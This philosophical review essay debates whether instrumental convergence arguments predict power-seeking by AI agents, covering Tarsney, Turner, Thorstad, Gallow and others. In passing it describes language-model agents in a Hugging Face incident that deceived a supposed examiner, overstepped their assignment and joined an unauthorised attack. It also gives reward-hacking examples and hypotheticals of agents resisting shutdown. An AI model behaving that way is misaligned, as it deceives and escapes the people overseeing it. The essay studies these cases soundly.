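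Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and he makes "wider" precise in four ways. This definition differs from the ordinary sense of power and from the one in the power-seeking theorems, though it is closer to the latter.

| Notion of power | When position A gives more power than position B | How strongly it converges |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and more | Strictly |
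| Interiority | Every lottery in B lies inside A's range and away from its edge | Absolutely |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weakly |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strictly |

In the first result, A's menu contains everything on B's menu and something extra, so A can never be worse, and some random agents will want the extra lottery. In the second, B's lotteries all lie well inside A's range, so an agent at A can take whatever it would have chosen at B and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains from this shift, so a random agent picks A with probability one.

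Relabelling weakens the results because an extra option may matter only to agents that would choose A anyway. In Tarsney's example, A and B each make a different outcome more likely, and the extra lottery at A favours A's outcome even more heavily. Agents that prefer B's outcome still choose B, so the odds between choosing A and choosing B remain even.

With some idealisation, several of Bostrom's instrumental goals fit this framework. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could have obtained the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, so survival never shrinks the menu. Free information never shrinks it either, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Money or energy might widen the menu in every direction, though Tarsney considers this a greater idealisation, because the resource would have to help with any end at all. The results also imply that, where interiority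 holds, any agent with a preference will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

Tarsney finds this element of truth in the thesis. But real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so real options rarely stand in either of the first two relations. He also proves that no ranking of *every* pair of positions by power could be convergent in even the weak sense and still predict what random agents choose.

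His proof works for three or more outcomes and is easiest to see with four. One position lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets the agent raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and three at 0, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We therefore can't say which position gives more power, or which one a random agent would probably choose, without knowing which type of agent is more common.

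So Tarsney doubts that instrumental convergence will predict much about agents whose goals we don't know, except when they could gain absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected utility maximiser can do better than that. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so an agent with a good chance of getting it will be tempted to try unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require very large sacrifices. If future agents have many rivals, as even the most powerful people do, the thesis may predict relatively little about them.

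This helps the defender, because no current language-model agent has a serious chance of absolute power, so on Tarsney's account we should not have expected much power-seeking from them. But the conditional is still not a forecast about their successors, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think that real agents' goals will be random or close to it. Their values may predictably make them disinclined to seek power. An agent with a strong enough aversion to power-seeking would refuse power even when taking it would otherwise maximise expected utility. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the two possibilities may cancel out. But we do know something about language models, because developers train them to follow instructions and respect limits.

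Even an agent that does seek power in Tarsney's sense need not take it from anyone. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

### Whether the danger is in the plans

Some defenders think it is a mistake to focus on the agent. Zack Davis locates instrumental convergence in the space of possible plans, a view that Turner rejects. Rob Bensinger makes the argument at more length in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He asks us to pick a plan at random from all the plans that could be written down, with some weighting by length. We know only that the plan would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a brain on a computer. He argues that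 carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

His reasons are that a plan for something so difficult usually involves acquiring capabilities that could be used for many other dangerous things, and that such a plan is more likely to work if it also gathers resources and removes threats. People are affected on both counts, because they are made of usable material, depend on more of it, and could build a rival AI. He concludes that the danger is "in the task itself" and not in some murky property of agents.

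If that were right, the supposition that language-model agents do not seek power would hardly matter. An agent with no final goals could still write a plan that kills everyone if somebody asked it for something difficult enough. We would learn very little from good behaviour on ordinary office work.

Turner's reply, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, begins by distinguishing two claims that apply the word "most" to different things. Bostrom claims that most goals give an agent reason to do similar things. Bensinger claims that most successful plans for a hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. Either claim could be true without the other.

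He then distinguishes what the world determines from what the agent determines. He imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to a room of bananas and the other to a room of apples. With only a few minutes to spend, he can't eat both, whatever he wants and however he thinks. The building determines his options but not which door he takes.

The same is true of an AI system choosing a plan. Bensinger's argument tacitly assumes a system that picks whichever plan is most likely to succeed:

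f_pure(Plans) = the plan p in Plans with the highest probability of success.

Turner compares this with a system that works under a safety constraint, which he assumes for the sake of argument to be correct:

f_safe(Plans) = the *safe* plan p in Plans with the highest probability of success.

Suppose that the best plan overall has a 90% chance of success and involves breaking into other people's computers, and that the best safe plan has a 70% chance. Given the same plans in the same world, a system that picks the plan most likely to succeed breaks into the computers, while a system that insists on safety accepts the lower chance. The 20-point difference is the "alignment tax", the chance of success given up for safety. The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether a system accepts it depends on how the system chooses. The danger would come from the task itself if there were no safe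 way to do it, as with torturing everyone forever, and entirely from the system if safe plans were easy to find and worked just as well.

Both kinds of convergence therefore need an assumption about how the system selects plans. For Bostrom's kind, we have to know how a system turns its goals into actions, and the power-seeking theorems make their assumptions about this too. For Bensinger's kind, we have to know how likely the system is to come up with each successful plan. We could assume that the likelihood depends on the plan's length, but an AI with an aversion to lying would weight plans differently.

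A commenter on Turner's article objected that Turner's point about what is possible in principle doesn't settle the question. The commenter gave the example of two containers of gas joined by an opening with a sliding door. If you try to close the door while the gas is bunched on one side, you will fail, and a good first explanation is that hardly any arrangements of the particles are bunched that way. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door fast enough could succeed, but the explanation is still a good one. "Most successful plans kill everyone" may be a good first explanation in the same way, though the commenter had no firm view on whether it is.

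That seems right, but counting arrangements works for a gas because we know that the particles mix and that nothing is sorting them. Training, by contrast, is a sorting process. It may sort badly, but we can't assume that it leaves the odds the same as in a random draw.

Bensinger addresses this gap with the kind of premise that Turner says the argument needs. He claims that the systems current machine learning will give us are, in the respects that count, more like a plan drawn at random than like the work of a civilisation of human geniuses. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation of machine learning systems. He thinks the claim also applies to systems trained to imitate people, since a system can model people without resembling them, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. But the cloud comparison shows only that an imitator *might* choose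 its plans in an alien way, not that it will.

Turner leaves open the weaker claim that training a system hard for success will tend to make it choose dangerous plans, partly because so many successful plans are dangerous. This claim is about what training does, and people can investigate it.

### Whether anyone can check the condition

The instrumental convergence argument predicts nothing if nobody checks whether an agent meets its conditions. A defender can then count every harmful agent as a success for the argument and explain away every harmless one by saying that it wasn't capable enough or had the wrong sort of goals.

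The post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* responds to a version of this charge. Although it grants that clinging to an almost purely theoretical view despite experiments looks irrational, it argues that it isn't, because the theory and the experiments are about different things. But if today's systems provide nearly no data, neither does the attack on Hugging Face, so a defender of the argument can't cite it as confirmation while dismissing the models that complied with shutdown.

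Soares has a better answer because he treats wanting as a matter of degree. If wants grow along with the ability to complete long tasks, we can check whether he is right before some final kind of AI arrives. Companies are also working hard to make the argument's condition true. A later review of Soares's post points out that language models' failure to pursue long-term goals on their own sounds like good news to someone worried about safety, but like an engineering problem to an investor.

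Soares writes that success at long tasks without more wanting would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". It is hard to see how anyone could observe such a counterexample. By "wanting" he means only that an agent keeps returning to its target, and any agent that finishes a long task despite many obstacles has done that. He admits that the connection between wanting and success at long tasks feels almost tautological.

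Two of his other claims are riskier. One is that an agent's real target is very unlikely to be exactly what its programmers intended, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and they then invented birth control. The other is that an agent good at removing obstacles will treat a person who tries to shut it down as another obstacle. If agents could work through setbacks for weeks, change targets whenever the user asked, and stop halfway when told to, that would be strong evidence against both claims.

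The evidence so far is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stopped in the middle of a task when their instructions were clear enough, but the task was a list of maths problems, not a long project. The Hugging Face agents treated the limits of their assignment as obstacles, which is closer to what Soares would predict.

Bensinger's premise about machine learning also implies a test, although he doesn't describe it as one. If systems solved very hard scientific problems using plans that a careful research group would approve of, that would be evidence that training does not sample plans at random. Tarsney's theorems are mathematics, so no such test can disprove them, but applying them assumes that a real agent is enough like a random one. A dependable aversion to taking power, even when power would help, would be good evidence against that assumption.

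Tarsney expects the thesis to predict most when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power. This is the hardest case for everyone, because nobody can safely give an agent that chance to see what it does. Defenders conclude that we shouldn't wait for the evidence. A critic can agree and still point out that this makes the untested premises more important. Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to try for power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off, but that depends on facts about its goals that he deliberately leaves out of his framework.

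Defenders also need to be careful with the word "suitable". The review of Soares's post notes that an agent could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that integrity could win whenever the two conflict. If developers built many capable agents like this and none sought power, a defender could still say that their goals had not been suitable. But "suitable" would then mean only "likely to make an agent seek power". To avoid this, defenders have to say which goals are suitable before finding out what the agents do.

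## The view that the argument fails on its own terms

Some critics think the argument's reasoning is flawed regardless of how any real agent behaves, so evidence about language models could neither refute nor repair it. They differ from defenders who call the argument conditional and are waiting for agents that meet its condition. If the critics are right, whether language-model agents seek power matters much less for judging the argument.

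### How much power the argument needs

Thorstad objects to how much the argument has to prove. He examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI agents and there will be strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith's next premise is that building aligned agents will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The remaining premises are that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this will scale until humanity has no power left, and that this outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

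Goal Pursuit is too weak to support the argument's last steps, because it leaves open how far agents will pursue things like power. So Thorstad formulates a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

People satisfy Goal Pursuit without coming close to satisfying the stronger claim. Thorstad very much hopes to receive his salary every month, but he says he would not rob a bank for the money, and far fewer people would rob one than hope to be paid. Almost nobody tries to take permanent control of humanity, and he doesn't think this is only because they expect to fail. He says most people find the prospect of world domination "rather unappealing". An artificial agent would be different only if, besides finding power useful, it cared so little about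 everything else that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to get it.

Defenders have offered some arguments about how much power an agent would seek. Bostrom's paperclip maker never stops checking its 32 paperclips, because it has no other use for its resources. Tarsney showed that an agent that maximises expected utility will find near-absolute power very tempting if it has a good chance of getting it. But the paperclip maker has only one goal, and Tarsney allows that a strong enough aversion to taking power would change his result. Thorstad uses the bank example to point out that ordinary agents have other goals and aversions, so neither argument does much to answer his challenge.

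A better reply is that he asks for too much. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, and a single very capable one might be enough, so the argument doesn't require a wide range of agents to seek power. But a defender who gives up the wide range also gives up the main attraction of instrumental convergence, which was that we could expect trouble without knowing what a system wants. The defender then needs a reason to expect trouble from some particular kind of system.

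### Whether bad training could produce such an agent

The usual reason is misalignment. A misaligned agent has goals, or behaves in ways, that people did not intend or would not want. The informal argument that Thorstad considers is that humanity will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that they would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

Thorstad replies that misalignment varies in severity. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. The argument works only if agents are much more severely misaligned. They might, for example, give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or they might give that harm a reasonable weight but value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm, which he calls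 "rapid swamping".

Reward mis-specification, in which developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want, can produce a misaligned agent. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick when the system let go. The system learned to stand the red brick on its end and let it fall.

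The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem, in which the reward may be fine but the agent learns a goal that fits it only in the training environment, as with the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. Researchers also trained an agent to harvest trees where trees were plentiful. It learned to chop them down as quickly as possible, and then deforested environments where trees were scarce.

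Thorstad accepts that both problems occur and that developers may fail to notice them, partly because an agent with bad goals could have reason to hide them. But he denies that anyone has shown the problems will become as severe as the argument requires. Russell's story is plausible if developers have to write a machine's goal as a short formula, but a language model receives its instructions in ordinary language and has learned a great deal about what people mean by them. Thorstad expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. Many of the standard examples involve very simple systems, and he knows of none that comes close to what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

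The attack on Hugging Face makes the second of these replies harder to accept as it stands. The agents were far more capable and far more broadly trained than any that have hoarded keys in a game, yet they spent days trying to deceive an examiner that did not exist. Most of them pursued little more than a passing score, and this is not an example of catastrophic power-seeking. But it suggests that more capable systems can develop new kinds of failure as the old ones disappear.

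### What a chatbot's answers are worth

To support his case, Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked if it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, answering that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected collecting keys without opening chests, on the grounds that the game gave points only for chests.

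The answers show that the model understood the instruction. It did not take "as quickly as possible" to override every other concern. This distinguishes it from the agent with the bucket, which could not have understood any instruction. When a system decides what to do by interpreting a request, better understanding should prevent some accidents.

But Russell's worry still applies if a system understands what people want and does something else. GPT-4o was answering a question about a hypothetical machine, and its developers had trained it to give acceptable answers. It had no laboratory, tools or task to finish. A refusal in those conditions is weak evidence about what an agent would do after a hundred failed attempts at a real task.

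The Hugging Face transcripts show the gap clearly. Agents wrote that the user had not authorised the attack, and then took part in it. If someone had asked them beforehand whether an agent should break into another company's systems to pass a test, their answer might well have been as good as GPT-4o's.

A conversation Clark reports in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* raises the same problem on a much smaller scale. ChatGPT had twice ended an answer with a teaser, and the columnist asked why it wanted to talk about things and what its incentive was. It replied that "want" was a figure of speech, but that there was "optimization pressure" behind its conversational tactics. Clark wondered whether a system could be completely candid about its own incentive and still act on it. One chat can't settle this, and ChatGPT's explanation of its own habits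 may be wrong, but describing a habit correctly is clearly compatible with having it.

We should discount a model's alarming answers for the same reason, including any plans it writes for seizing resources. Anyone who dismisses those plans as mere text can't treat a polite refusal as a measure of the model's values. Thorstad's stronger point, which doesn't depend on the chatbot, is that people who predict catastrophic misalignment must show that ordinary faults will grow into it, and listing ordinary faults doesn't show this.

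### Desires drawn at random

Thorstad asks what agents with a mixture of concerns would do. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants more of the argument's assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices this makes more likely. He thinks it is fair to doubt that intelligent machines must have desires, or that training would produce random ones, but he sets both doubts aside.

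Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes whether something is worth having from whether it is worth pursuing, because pursuing it has costs. Some people reply that these costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes we know something about the agent's desires. The argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

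Defining power generously doesn't help the argument either. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, it is useful to have, but so is anything else that might serve some end and can be had without giving anything up.

Gallow posted a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, before its publication, and most of the online debate is about the draft. The published abstract has the same three biases and conclusion as the draft.

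In Gallow's model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, including what Sia does. Sia's desires determine a numerical value for each world, and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow makes three assumptions about our uncertainty over these values. We expect the same value for every world, we think a value above that expected value is as likely as one equally far below it, and learning the value of some worlds gives us no information about the value of others.

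His Proposition 3 follows from these conditions. For any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. Sia might, for example, have to choose between staying on and shutting down. For any set of desires on which staying on is better, we can construct another by reflecting the value of every world around the average, so that a world 3 points above the average moves to 3 points below it. Shutting down is better by the same margin on the new desires. The two sets of desires are equally likely, so Sia is as likely to prefer shutting down as staying on. The same reasoning applies to gathering resources or leaving them alone.

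Each possible world in Gallow's argument covers the whole of history, and Sia can have desires about worlds in which it no longer exists. If its desires are drawn at random, a world without Sia is no more likely to score badly than any other, even though death seems bad for nearly any plan.

Even odds between each pair of acts do not guarantee even odds among three or more, and this is where his first bias comes from. Suppose that the values of worlds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread σ for each. If an act leads to worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, our uncertainty about its expected utility has a spread of

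σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

The value of an act that leads to one world for certain has a spread of σ. If an act might lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, the spread is σ/2, because high and low values tend to cancel out. When there are three or more acts, one with a larger spread is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. Sia chooses the best act, and so leans towards acts that leave less to chance. With only two acts, each is equally likely to be the best. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

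A bias towards leaving less to chance need not favour survival or self-improvement. An agent that improves its own mind may not know what it will choose afterwards, and if Sia is very disruptive, the future may be more predictable without it. In the discussion of the draft, one reader asked whether the bias would favour eliminating other agents, since they are unpredictable. Gallow replied that a plan to eliminate people has to respond to whatever they do, so it may leave more to chance than leaving them alone would.

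His second bias is towards keeping one's present desires, and a small decision shows how it arises. Sia will soon choose between two prizes, A and B. Before that, it can keep its desires or change them, and if it changes them it will certainly choose B. There are three worlds it could bring about:

- It keeps its desires and takes A.
- It keeps its desires and takes B.
- It changes its desires and takes B.

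If Sia keeps its desires, it can take whichever prize gives the better of the first two worlds. It should therefore change them only if it values the third world above both. When the three values are independent and have the same distribution, each world has a 1/3 chance of being the best, so Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. With nine prizes instead of two, the probability would be 9/10, because Sia could choose among all nine if it kept its desires, while a future self with changed desires would still settle on one.

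Bostrom had made the same prediction, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia plays a game with 100 prizes, in which it sees one each day and can take it or wait. Taking a prize ends the game, and Sia must take the last one if it has refused the rest. Suppose Sia also settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, which Gallow calls resolute choice. There are 100 plans, one for each prize, and each is equally likely to be the best. Only one plan takes the first prize, so Sia waits on the first day with probability 99%.

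Gallow gives an example of how this differs from seeking power, though the two seem close. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette. If every plan is equally likely, Sia will probably pull the trigger. The bias is towards acts that allow more choices, even if those acts don't make the choices secure.

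Thorstad uses this result against the step from keeping options open to disempowering humanity. A world without people has fewer agents to interact with, so getting rid of people might close off options. Gallow himself says he has no sense of how the biases towards predictability and further choices would balance in real decisions. He uses "bias" to mean only that an act has a better than 1-in-*n* chance when there are *n* acts to choose from, which is much weaker than the claim that catastrophe is the default.

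### The reply that Proposition 3 compares the wrong things

One reader on LessWrong argued that Gallow's theorem is true but irrelevant to instrumental convergence. The reader imagined an agent that can make a million small changes to the world. One plan makes a million specified small changes. Another improves the agent's technology first and then makes 999,999 specified larger ones. The reader accepted that Proposition 3 gives even odds between these two plans, but replied that instrumental convergence is about whether the best plan is likely to begin by improving technology. Almost every best plan could begin that way, even though no particular plan is favoured.

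Gallow's own prize game shows that the reader is right about the logic. The odds between the plan of accepting the first prize and the plan of accepting the fiftieth are even, as Proposition 3 requires, yet Sia almost certainly waits on the first day. So we can't infer from Proposition 3 that a random agent has no tendency towards survival or resources as a *first step*. In longer decisions, whether it has one depends on the later steps.

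The reader's first comment had described a similar agent without comparing particular plans. Gallow had answered that two of his biases have opposite effects in that case. If improving technology leads to more choices, more plans will begin with it, but those plans may leave more to chance. He had no idea which effect would be stronger. The reader replied with the comparison of the two plans and a version of the case that removes both effects. In this version, nothing happens by chance, and the agent has the same number of actions available whether or not it improves its technology. The improvement only makes each action larger. The reader thought that improving technology would still have a clear advantage, but conceded that this depended a little on the distribution of desires.

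The bias depends a great deal on whether the values of different outcomes are independent. Suppose that a machine has two days to adjust a dial that starts at 0. If it spends the first day building a tool, it can move the dial to −10 or +10 on the second. If it doesn't, it can move the dial only to −1 or +1. When the values of these four outcomes are independent, as Gallow assumes, the best outcome requires the tool exactly half the time, so there is no bias toward building it.

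If the machine's goal is to set the dial as high or as low as possible, the tool is always worth building. If its goal is to set the dial close to a particular number, and that number is equally likely to be anywhere between −20 and 20, the tool is worth building nearly three-quarters of the time.

In these last two cases, unlike the earlier ones, the machine gives similar values to similar outcomes. Several readers of the draft objected that any realistic agent would do this, and that Gallow's third condition rules this out. If an agent likes a world with a thousand paperclips, we should expect it to like a world with a thousand and one. Larger changes then give it a better chance of reaching an outcome it likes.

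This is a serious objection to Gallow's claim that survival and resources are not convergent, but it doesn't establish that they are. The reader got a bias towards resources only by assuming something about the shape of an agent's desires, and a stronger assumption produced a stronger bias. Gallow told another critic that, out of charity to the thesis, he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find, and he asked for a better one, which seems fair.

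### The charge that the thesis is too murky to test

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) makes a broader complaint, mainly that people have used "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the world. Arepo, who posts under that name on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, claims no expertise, only some 200 to 300 hours of recent study of technical AI safety. Arepo suspects that no definition can fix the problem, and argues that even the best interpretation of the thesis predicts AI behaviour much worse than a good general model should.

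The argument is unclear partly because "instrumental convergence" refers both to the claim that power would be useful to agents and to the claim that agents will pursue it. The word "useful" also needs explaining. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. Two accounts are available, one based on probability and the other on fit, and the paper argues that neither supports the conclusion that agents would be dangerous.

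Calling the thesis incoherent is still too strong. Tarsney and Gallow both stated versions of it clearly enough to prove things about them, and some of what they proved supports it. Their work does justify the narrower criticism that the precise versions mostly predict much less than people want from the informal one. People nonetheless treat the informal version as if it had the same authority. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power is an exception because it is both precise and alarming, but it has little bearing on agents that have no prospect of such power.

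Arepo complains both that the thesis is too vague to predict anything and that it predicted the behaviour of language models badly. These complaints are in some tension, because the models' behaviour can't count against a thesis that made no predictions about it. Arepo avoids a contradiction by making the second complaint only about the best interpretation of the thesis, but a defender can reject that interpretation, and vagueness makes this easier. The essay also reviews how people have used the idea to explain the attack on Hugging Face. Such explanations do little to support the idea if its supporters could have explained restraint just as easily.

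Arepo also argues from track records, claiming that instrumental convergence belongs to a class of sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, and that such predictions have rarely come true. This argument is weaker because its conclusion depends on which predictions we put in the class. A critic in the comments disputed the choice. A defender of the essay replied that the point was fairly tangential, and asked for specific predictions that had come true and a reason they should raise our confidence in instrumental convergence.

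The defender also questioned the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the thesis's best-known advocates, citing his scepticism about deep learning and his insistence that there would be no warning shot. Yudkowsky could have been wrong about both and still be right about power-seeking. The request for a logical link therefore applies here too, and his record on other subjects, good or bad, is only weak evidence about the thesis.

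Arepo wants to replace instrumental convergence with a more grounded framework, and worries that relying on instrumental convergence makes the effective altruism movement less useful or even harmful by justifying warlike and nationalistic sentiment. These effects would be reasons to be careful with the argument, but they would not show that it is unsound.

### Where the critics disagree

The three critics disagree about what is wrong with the instrumental convergence thesis. Arepo suspects that nobody can state it properly. Gallow states it and finds "grains of truth" in it. Thorstad states a version, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that is strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking, but says nobody has given a good enough reason to believe it. If Thorstad is right that this version is clear but poorly supported, the thesis needs better arguments, and Arepo is wrong to give up on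 defining it.

Thorstad and Gallow also differ over whether we can learn anything from random desires. Among other objections to the power-seeking theorems, Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about what it will do by shuffling those values. Much the same objection applies to Gallow's percentages. Gallow might not mind, since he adopted the random draw to give Bostrom's argument a fair hearing and thinks there are reasonable doubts about it. But Thorstad can then use Gallow's results only against defenders who accept the random draw, and can't rely on them as forecasts himself.

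These critics would also learn different things from language-model agents that did not seek power. Gallow calls for less speculation and more careful empirical work, but his theorems describe perfectly rational agents with random desires. Trained models are not drawn from that population, so their restraint would not affect his proofs. Thorstad would take it as some evidence that capable systems do not misgeneralise as badly as simple ones, as he already does with GPT-4o. Arepo would count it as another failed prediction, provided that defenders agreed the thesis had predicted power-seeking.

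## The view that a failed argument can still expose mistaken assumptions

A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. If all the premises had looked plausible, finding the false one corrects a belief that people might never have questioned. On this view, if language-model agents turned out not to seek power, the instrumental convergence argument would have failed, and working out why would show us that we had been wrong about goals, agents or probability.

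No single author holds this whole view. Thorstad demands that people spell out their assumptions about artificial agents, Gallow proves that assuming random desires lets us predict rather little, and Turner points out that a forecast needs some account of how a system selects its plans. The comparison with famous paradoxes makes the view attractive, but it is a further step and needs its own defence.

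### Thorstad's lessons about method

Thorstad closes his critique with advice on method, beginning with the word "power", which he says few versions of the argument discuss at any length. Adam Bales distinguishes three things that the "disempowerment" of humanity might mean, and argues that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The power-seeking theorems use none of the three. In the theorems, an agent gains power by getting into a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

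Whether any prediction has failed depends on what "power" means. A language-model agent that reads the manual before repairing a program puts itself in a better position to do many things. It has sought power in something like the theorems' sense, and agents do this routinely. The supposition that they do not seek power is about control over resources or people. The theorems and the supposition could therefore both be true. Anyone who saw a conflict between them would have used "power" in two senses, and because the mistake would be in the reasoning, there would be no point in looking for a false premise.

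Thorstad calls his other lesson "Nothing from nothing". Many authors thought the argument was powerful because it seemed to need so few assumptions about what artificial agents are like. Thorstad thinks Gallow's results cast doubt on this, and he suggests that the missing assumptions might have to come from the system's architecture, its capacity to learn, and its training environment. He expects that filling them in would "clarify and deepen" the argument.

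Thorstad objects that nobody has supported the argument's premises well enough, but a poorly supported premise can still be true. The view that a failed argument exposes a mistake requires one of the premises to be false, and it relies on the behaviour of real agents to show that one is.

### Three ways to draw a chord

Reasoning about the goals an agent might have had requires estimating how likely each goal is. The principle of indifference is the rule that, without any information, all possibilities should be treated as equally likely. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that shows how this rule can go wrong.

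Draw a circle, and inside it an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand found three answers:

- **1/3.** Choose two points on the circle at random and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, and this arc is a third of the circle.
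- **1/2.** Choose a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Turn the triangle so that one side crosses the same radius at a right angle. That side crosses exactly halfway along, and any chord nearer the centre is longer.
- **1/4.** Choose a random point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, and the smaller circle has a quarter of the area.

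The calculations are all correct, but they give different answers because "at random" can mean spreading the chances evenly over the circumference, along a radius, or across the circle's area. Half the points on a radius lie in its inner half, but only a quarter of the points inside the circle lie that close to the centre. Bertrand's question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord, even though it sounds complete.

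The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the correct answer is 1/2. He reasoned that since the question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, the answer should not depend on them, and only 1/2 meets that requirement. You would also get 1/2 by throwing straws at the circle from far away. But in 2015 Alon Drory argued that the same style of reasoning can yield any of Bertrand's answers, depending on the physical procedure you assume. If you throw a dart at the circle and use the spot where it lands as the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4. If you spin a pointer to choose one end of the chord and spin it again to choose the direction, the answer is 1/3.

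Counting possible goals raises a similar difficulty. An online post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, describes the general pattern as drawing from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, so that we will probably get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In the post's example, a superintelligent AI's goal comes from a vast space of possible goals, and the goals compatible with human survival make up only a tiny part of it. But to call that part tiny, we need a way of measuring the space. The dial-turning machine had reason to build its tool half the time, nearly three-quarters of the time or always, depending only on how we chose its goal.

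The power-seeking theorems avoid part of this problem because they hold for any starting distribution and count the ways of swapping rewards among states. But that count depends on how the model divides the world into states.

The chord problem casts doubt on every figure that someone reaches by assuming that all goals are equally likely, including reassuring ones such as Gallow's even odds between staying on and shutting down. It can't show that trained agents have harmless goals. It suggests looking at the procedure that selects an agent's goals, which for real agents is training.

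Experiments have already shown that one counting argument of this kind fails. Far more settings of a large neural network's parameters would memorise its training data and fail on new cases than would do well on both, yet trained networks often do well on new cases. Researchers had to train networks to learn this, because the philosophical objections to the principle of indifference give no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

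### A description that nothing fits

A set is a collection considered as a single thing. Early set theorists assumed that any clear condition picks out a set. "Is a teacup" picks out the set of all teacups, and "is a teacup and is not a teacup" picks out the set with no members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* describes how Bertrand Russell found, in or around 1901, a condition for which this assumption fails.

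The set of all teacups is not itself a teacup, so it is not a member of itself. Now gather every set of this kind, and nothing else, into one big set called R. Does R belong to itself? Suppose it does. R contains only sets that don't belong to themselves, so R can't be one of its own members after all. Suppose it doesn't. Then R is exactly the kind of set that R gathers up, so it does belong to itself. In symbols:

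R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R

We understand every word in the description of R, and nothing can possibly fit it.

In June 1902, Russell told the German logician Gottlob Frege about the contradiction. Frege was trying to derive arithmetic from logic, and the second volume of his main work was in press. He had not adopted as an axiom the assumption that every condition determines a set, but it followed from one of his axioms, basic law V. Within days he traced the contradiction to that law and wrote back that it was false. Nobody has identified a particular mistaken premise in this way for instrumental convergence.

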